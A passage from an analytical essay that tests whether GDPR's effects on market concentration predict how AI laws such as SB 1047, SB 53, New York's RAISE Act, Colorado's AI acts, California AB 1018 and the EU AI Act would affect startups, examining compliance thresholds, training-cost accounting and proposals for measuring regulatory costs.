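Andreessen Horowitz attributes any advantage the GDPR gave large companies to their lower compliance costs relative to revenue. Large companies may instead have gained because regulators were lenient with them.

GDPR gives some reason to suspect that large companies face weaker enforcement. A multinational deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its European headquarters, which for Google and Meta is Ireland. Johnson (2023) points out in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, a review of the field, that regulators' resources vary by country and that companies may prefer to settle where they expect a weak regulator. If a small vendor obeys the law while a large company changes little, the large company gains an advantage unrelated to fixed costs.

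The record of fines partly supports this. Regulators did act against big technology companies, but they acted late. Johnson notes that the seven largest fines as of September 2022 had all gone to Amazon, Meta and Google, and in May 2023 Meta was fined €1.2 billion. Until 2021, however, the largest GDPR fine on any of these companies was the €50 million that France imposed on Google in January 2019, about 0.04% of its parent company's revenue for the previous year and roughly a hundredth of the legal maximum. Nearly all the data in the studies above come from before 2020, when large companies had least to fear from GDPR.

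But lax enforcement can't be the whole explanation. Concentration among web vendors rose within a week of the deadline, before regulators had punished anybody. The websites chose which vendors to drop, perhaps because they trusted Google's lawyers more than a small vendor's, or because they couldn't do without Google. Google also declared itself a "controller" of the data it received from publishers' websites, as Jia and colleagues describe. This legal status widened its access to the data while leaving the publishers responsible for getting visitors' consent. And the rise in concentration lasted longest in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. One would expect the opposite if lax enforcement were the main cause.

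A good test of why large vendors gained would compare their gains in countries with strict and lenient regulators. If they gained because complying is cheaper for them, a lawmaker might exempt small companies or write a lighter law. If they gained because regulators didn't enforce the law against them, the remedy is to enforce it.

### What the law was for

None of these studies puts a value on privacy. Frey and Presidente say that their estimates don't measure the law's overall effect on welfare. Demirer told MIT Sloan that every policy has benefits as well as costs, and that the research on storage dealt only with costs to companies. Johnson writes that economists have studied consumers less than companies, largely because the benefits are so hard to measure.

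However, Johnson's review finds that companies collected and used less personal data after GDPR, which suggests that privacy improved. Some of the changes that hurt businesses also benefited privacy. When websites cut their use of vendors by 15%, the vendors lost business, but fewer companies received data about the sites' visitors, which was the law's purpose.

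## Do GDPR's effects predict what AI laws would do?

Evidence about GDPR carries over to an AI law only if that law puts similar duties on similar companies. People at Andreessen Horowitz have singled out five AI laws or bills for criticism: California's SB 1047 and AB 1018, New York's RAISE Act, Colorado's SB 205 and the EU AI Act. Some cover only the developers of very costly models, while others cover ordinary businesses that use software to choose job applicants, tenants or borrowers. Since 2024, governments have vetoed, rewritten, narrowed or postponed each of the five.

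| Law | Who has to comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations of almost any size that handle personal data | Enforceable since May 2018 |
| EU AI Act | Companies of any size with AI in a regulated category; extra duties for models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Partly in force; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Colorado SB 205 | Developers and business users of high-risk AI, with some relief below 50 employees | Replaced before it took effect |
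| Colorado SB 26-189, its replacement | Developers and users of AI that influences important decisions about people, at any size | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| California AB 1018 | Developers and users of automated decision systems | Narrowed in August 2026; still a bill on 1 September |
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Vetoed in September 2024 |
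| California SB 53, its successor | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as SB 53, after amendment | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

An operation is one arithmetic step in training a model, and 10²⁶ is a hundred trillion trillion of them.

### Laws for the largest models

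Under SB 1047, developers above the $100 million threshold would have had to report their safety work to a state agency, and could have been liable for a catastrophe if they had neglected good safety practice. After the veto, the bill's author wrote SB 53, which EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* calls a "pared down version". SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state.

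New York took a similar approach. Its RAISE Act first covered companies that had spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier (the most advanced) models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained of broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to SB 53. They replaced the spending test for large developers with a $500 million annual revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

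GDPR has no threshold like SB 1047's, so economists could look for losses among small technology companies and young startups. Hardly any of those companies would have come near SB 1047's threshold. The profits small companies lost under GDPR are very weak evidence about a law they don't have to obey.

On his podcast in August 2024, Sriram Krishnan put a version of this objection to Casado. He asked why a startup founder should care, since Meta and OpenAI have plenty of lawyers. Casado answered that $100 million "is not a lot" in AI, and that he worked with several private companies that would do training runs costing that much. He called a company that had raised $130 million and spent 80% of it on chips "a pretty modest startup".

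That company would have spent $104 million, just over the bill's threshold, but only if all of it went into one model. Casado thought the bill didn't make clear whether a developer had to count a single training run, several runs or five years of work on the same model. He also called his own view biased and acknowledged that people might not consider such a company a startup.

A $500,000 compliance cost would take a tenth of a very small company's revenue, but it is only 0.5% of the cost of a single $100 million training run. A company that can spend that much on training may reasonably worry about liability, but it can afford a lawyer, while some companies in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio have none.

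Casado also argued that thresholds go out of date. He said the industry had caught up "within a year and a half" with the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in President Biden's executive order. His timing was wrong, since the order was ten months old when he spoke, but the concern is reasonable. As chips improve, more companies can afford a given number of operations. A limit in dollars should go out of date more slowly, because cheaper chips let a developer do more training without spending more.

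### What does a model cost?

Perault and his colleague Guido Appenzeller made a more technical case in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (May 2025). They argue that neither training cost nor computing power separates small developers from large ones, because developers increasingly build on each other's models.

Training has three phases. In pre-training, a model learns general abilities from a huge amount of data. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from selected examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it improves through feedback on its output. Different companies may pay for different phases. If one company spends $10 million fine-tuning a model that another company spent $40 million pre-training, the fine-tuned model's cost could be counted as $10 million or $50 million.

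Their main example is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation, or training a smaller model on the output of a larger one. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to get its V3 model to produce reasoning traces, which are worked-out solutions to problems. It then fine-tuned Llama-70B, a free Meta model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about a million selected traces. Appenzeller and Perault put the cost of the final run at under $1,000. The research behind the traces probably cost millions, and they estimate that including all of Meta's and DeepSeek's related research would bring the total close to $1 billion.

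The low figure is plausible. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text. A million traces of 1,000 tokens each would need about 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A modern chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 290 hours, which would cost around $580 at $2 an hour. Reasoning traces are often longer, and at 5,000 tokens each the cost would be about $2,900. Either way, the final run would be thousands of times below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

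So the same model costs $1,000 or $1 billion depending on what one counts, and a $100 million threshold falls between the two. This is a good reason for a law to define its terms, but the bills had largely done so, and neither counted costs in the way that produces the $1 billion figure. SB 1047 counted the cost of the computing power used in training, not the research that came before it. The RAISE Act, as first signed, counted what a company had itself spent on computing power for frontier models, so a startup that fine-tuned Llama would not have had to include Meta's spending.

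If a regulator counts only the final training run, thresholds can cover too few models, because a capable model can fall below them. The RAISE Act set a separate $5 million limit for distilled models to address this. This gap is a problem for people who want the law to cover dangerous models, but it doesn't burden startups.

### Exempting companies by revenue

Appenzeller and Perault would rather set thresholds by revenue, because a company with high revenue has put a product on the market and can pay for lawyers and auditors. They reject a Colorado proposal with a $5 million cutoff, which they say would cover many startups. They also mention much higher figures of $550 billion, from an antitrust bill in Congress, and $100 billion, from a proposal in Texas.

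Those figures would exempt far more than startups. The antitrust bill's $550 billion threshold applied to either sales or market value. Applied to revenue alone, it would have exempted Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta on their 2024 results. Even a $100 billion threshold would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies SB 1047 was most clearly aimed at.

California and New York set a revenue threshold of $500 million and combined it with a test of computing power. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, explains that a "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a "large" one also has revenue above $500 million. The computing test is a rough guide to which models might be dangerous, and the revenue test to which developers can afford the paperwork. A startup that crosses the computing threshold before it has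 much revenue still has some duties, but not the full set.

Most of the GDPR argument therefore fails for these two laws. A fixed cost of $500,000 is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a company that trains no frontier model pays nothing directly. If only large companies bear a cost, its direct effect is to help their smaller rivals.

An AI law that exempts startups could still harm them indirectly. Casado pointed out that startups build on models that companies such as Meta and Google release for free. If liability led Meta to stop releasing them, startups would lose something valuable. Large customers might also demand the same safety documents from every supplier, exempt or not. Websites did something similar after GDPR, when they kept the biggest vendors and dropped smaller ones. The GDPR studies don't measure the first effect, and the second would depend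 on what AI customers ask for.

### Colorado's law is closer to GDPR

SB 205 looked much more like GDPR. It required deployers, the businesses that use high-risk AI systems, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Deployers could show this by running a risk-management programme, writing impact assessments, reviewing each system every year, telling people when AI played a substantial part in a decision about them, and letting them correct their data and appeal. The trade publication HR Dive reports that deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip some of these steps if they did not train the system on their own data and met certain other conditions.

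Colorado never put the law into practice. The legislature delayed it from February to June 2026, and in April Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it burdened interstate commerce. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes how the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. The court then paused enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the suit was still pending in October.

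By then Colorado had replaced the law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* drops the impact assessments and the general duty of care. Developers have to tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data went into it and where it fails. Deployers have to give notice that they use such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's part in it, and the person can ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

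Colorado's new law is narrower than the old one, but it has no exemption for small companies. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) contrasts it with California's new rules on automated decisions, which begin on the same day. California's rules take their scope from the state's privacy law, so they exempt many businesses with less than about $28 million in revenue. In Colorado, a five-person company that sells software for screening job applicants has to write the same documents as a large competitor. GDPR research is a reasonable guide to how the law would affect that company.

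GDPR is a less reliable guide to what would happen in the market as a whole. Colorado's law applies to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services, so many AI startups fall outside it. It excludes advertising, marketing and search, and advertising is where the rise in market concentration after GDPR lasted. Employers may still prefer a large vendor whose paperwork they trust. But the law voids contracts in which a vendor promises to pay for its customer's own unlawful discrimination, which removes one advantage of large vendors, since they could more easily afford to make that promise.

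California's AB 1018 is similar to Colorado's law. Its 2025 version required developers to evaluate their systems for unequal effects on different groups, hire outside auditors and name an employee to oversee compliance. Legislators revived the bill in August 2026 after amendments substantially narrowed it, according to Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). GovBuddy's *AB 1018* (2026), last checked on 1 September, still describes a bill that would require developers to do impact assessments.

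Like GDPR, the EU AI Act has no general exemption by size and reaches companies outside Europe. But it makes some allowance for small companies. GDPR caps fines at the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of revenue, while the Act caps small companies' fines at the lower, so a startup's fine can't be several times its revenue.

The comparison with GDPR is awkward for Andreessen Horowitz, which holds that governments should regulate the use of AI but not its development. GDPR mostly governs how organisations use people's data, and it most resembles laws like Colorado's, which mostly govern how businesses use AI. It least resembles SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, which regulate development and so conflict most clearly with the firm's position.

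### Objections that don't depend on size

The firm also makes arguments that don't depend on GDPR. One concerns open-source models, which a developer can't recall once it has released them. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote in September 2025 that the RAISE Act could stop a developer in Washington State from releasing a model because somebody might deploy it dangerously in New York. The developer might be liable even if it had prohibited using the model there.

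On his podcast, Krishnan, who opposed SB 1047, tried to give its supporters' answer that whoever releases a very large and sophisticated model should have a safety plan, run some checks and face the kind of liability that other industries face. He named Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, as broadly sympathetic. The bill would also have made anyone who spent over $10 million fine-tuning an open model responsible for the result, which would have protected the original developer from liability for some of what others might do with it.

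Colorado's new law goes further by making a developer liable for discrimination only when a customer uses its system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. A component's maker has no duties under the law if another company builds the component into a decision system without the maker's knowledge. These provisions address much of the firm's complaint about Colorado, although a developer who markets an open model for hiring or lending still has to comply.

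The firm also doubts that such laws make anyone safer. Casado said there was not "a shred of evidence" that the amount of computing power used in training was related to safety. He said he could spend $1 million training something dangerous on classified data, or $100 million training something harmless. Krishnan, arguing the other side, replied that the largest models are the most sophisticated, and that it makes sense to check those few because nobody knows whether they are dangerous.

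Casado's example shows that a size threshold would miss some dangerous models, but not that the largest ones are safe. In August 2024, when he said nobody had seen new kinds of threats, models were far less capable than they are now. His objection also counts against his colleagues' proposal, since a company's revenue is an even worse measure of its models' danger than their training costs are.

Perault and Ramaswamy argued that assessing catastrophic risk could distract a small developer from more ordinary safety problems. They also wrote that neither the RAISE Act nor AB 1018 had "a single provision" that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use. Yet earlier in the same post they quoted the RAISE Act's requirement that developers "implement appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That requires more than paperwork, though the safeguards might not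 work.

Instead, Casado suggested regulating deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and personal data that a model might reveal. About twenty minutes after calling GDPR a gift to the social networking monopolies, he said privacy law already covered such data, but "we may need to extend that too".

### What the laws cost

Direct measurements of what AI laws cost small and large companies would be better evidence than any analogy with GDPR. Compliance costs can't be measured yet for most of these laws because no company has had to comply with them. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but it applies mainly to large developers, so it can't provide much evidence about small ones. The AI Act is more promising because its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have applied to developers of very different sizes since August 2025.

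The official forecasts are of little help because they cover costs to government, not to startups or other businesses. A California committee expected the 2025 version of AB 1018 to cost local government agencies "possibly in the hundreds of millions of dollars annually", as Perault and Ramaswamy reported. Colorado's legislature set aside $46,190 and less than half of one employee's time for the state's law department to run SB 26-189. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) complained in October on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that Colorado had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost companies. The Chamber asked for such an analysis and for at least twelve months to comply.

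In April 2026, Ramaswamy and Perault of Andreessen Horowitz also acknowledged that courts almost never have good data on the costs and benefits of state AI laws, even though the dormant Commerce Clause requires judges to weigh them. They added that the test is vague. Judges can strike down a law only if its costs are "clearly excessive", so a law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit may survive, but nobody knows whether $3 or $4 would be too much.

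Ramaswamy and Perault proposed that every state AI bill come with an estimate of its burdens, evidence for its benefits and a list of the alternatives that legislators rejected. A government office would check every six to twelve months whether the predictions had come true. The federal office that reviews regulations would analyse the state laws that look most burdensome, and companies could report their costs anonymously through a Commerce Department website. States could also test rules in pilot programmes before adopting them. To help judges use the results, the two also suggested economics training and fellowships that would place specialists in the courts.

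The proposals are fairly even-handed. Ramaswamy and Perault want evidence on benefits as well as costs, and they accept that a better record would help some laws survive a challenge. The main weakness is voluntary reporting, because the companies that most dislike a law have the strongest reason to report, and to report high costs.

The website's planned list of questions also leaves out company size, which is surprising from a firm that speaks for Little Tech. The questions cover where a company's costs arise and whether a law shifts them to other states. Without revenue and headcount, the data could show that a law was expensive, but not whether it cost small companies more than large ones.
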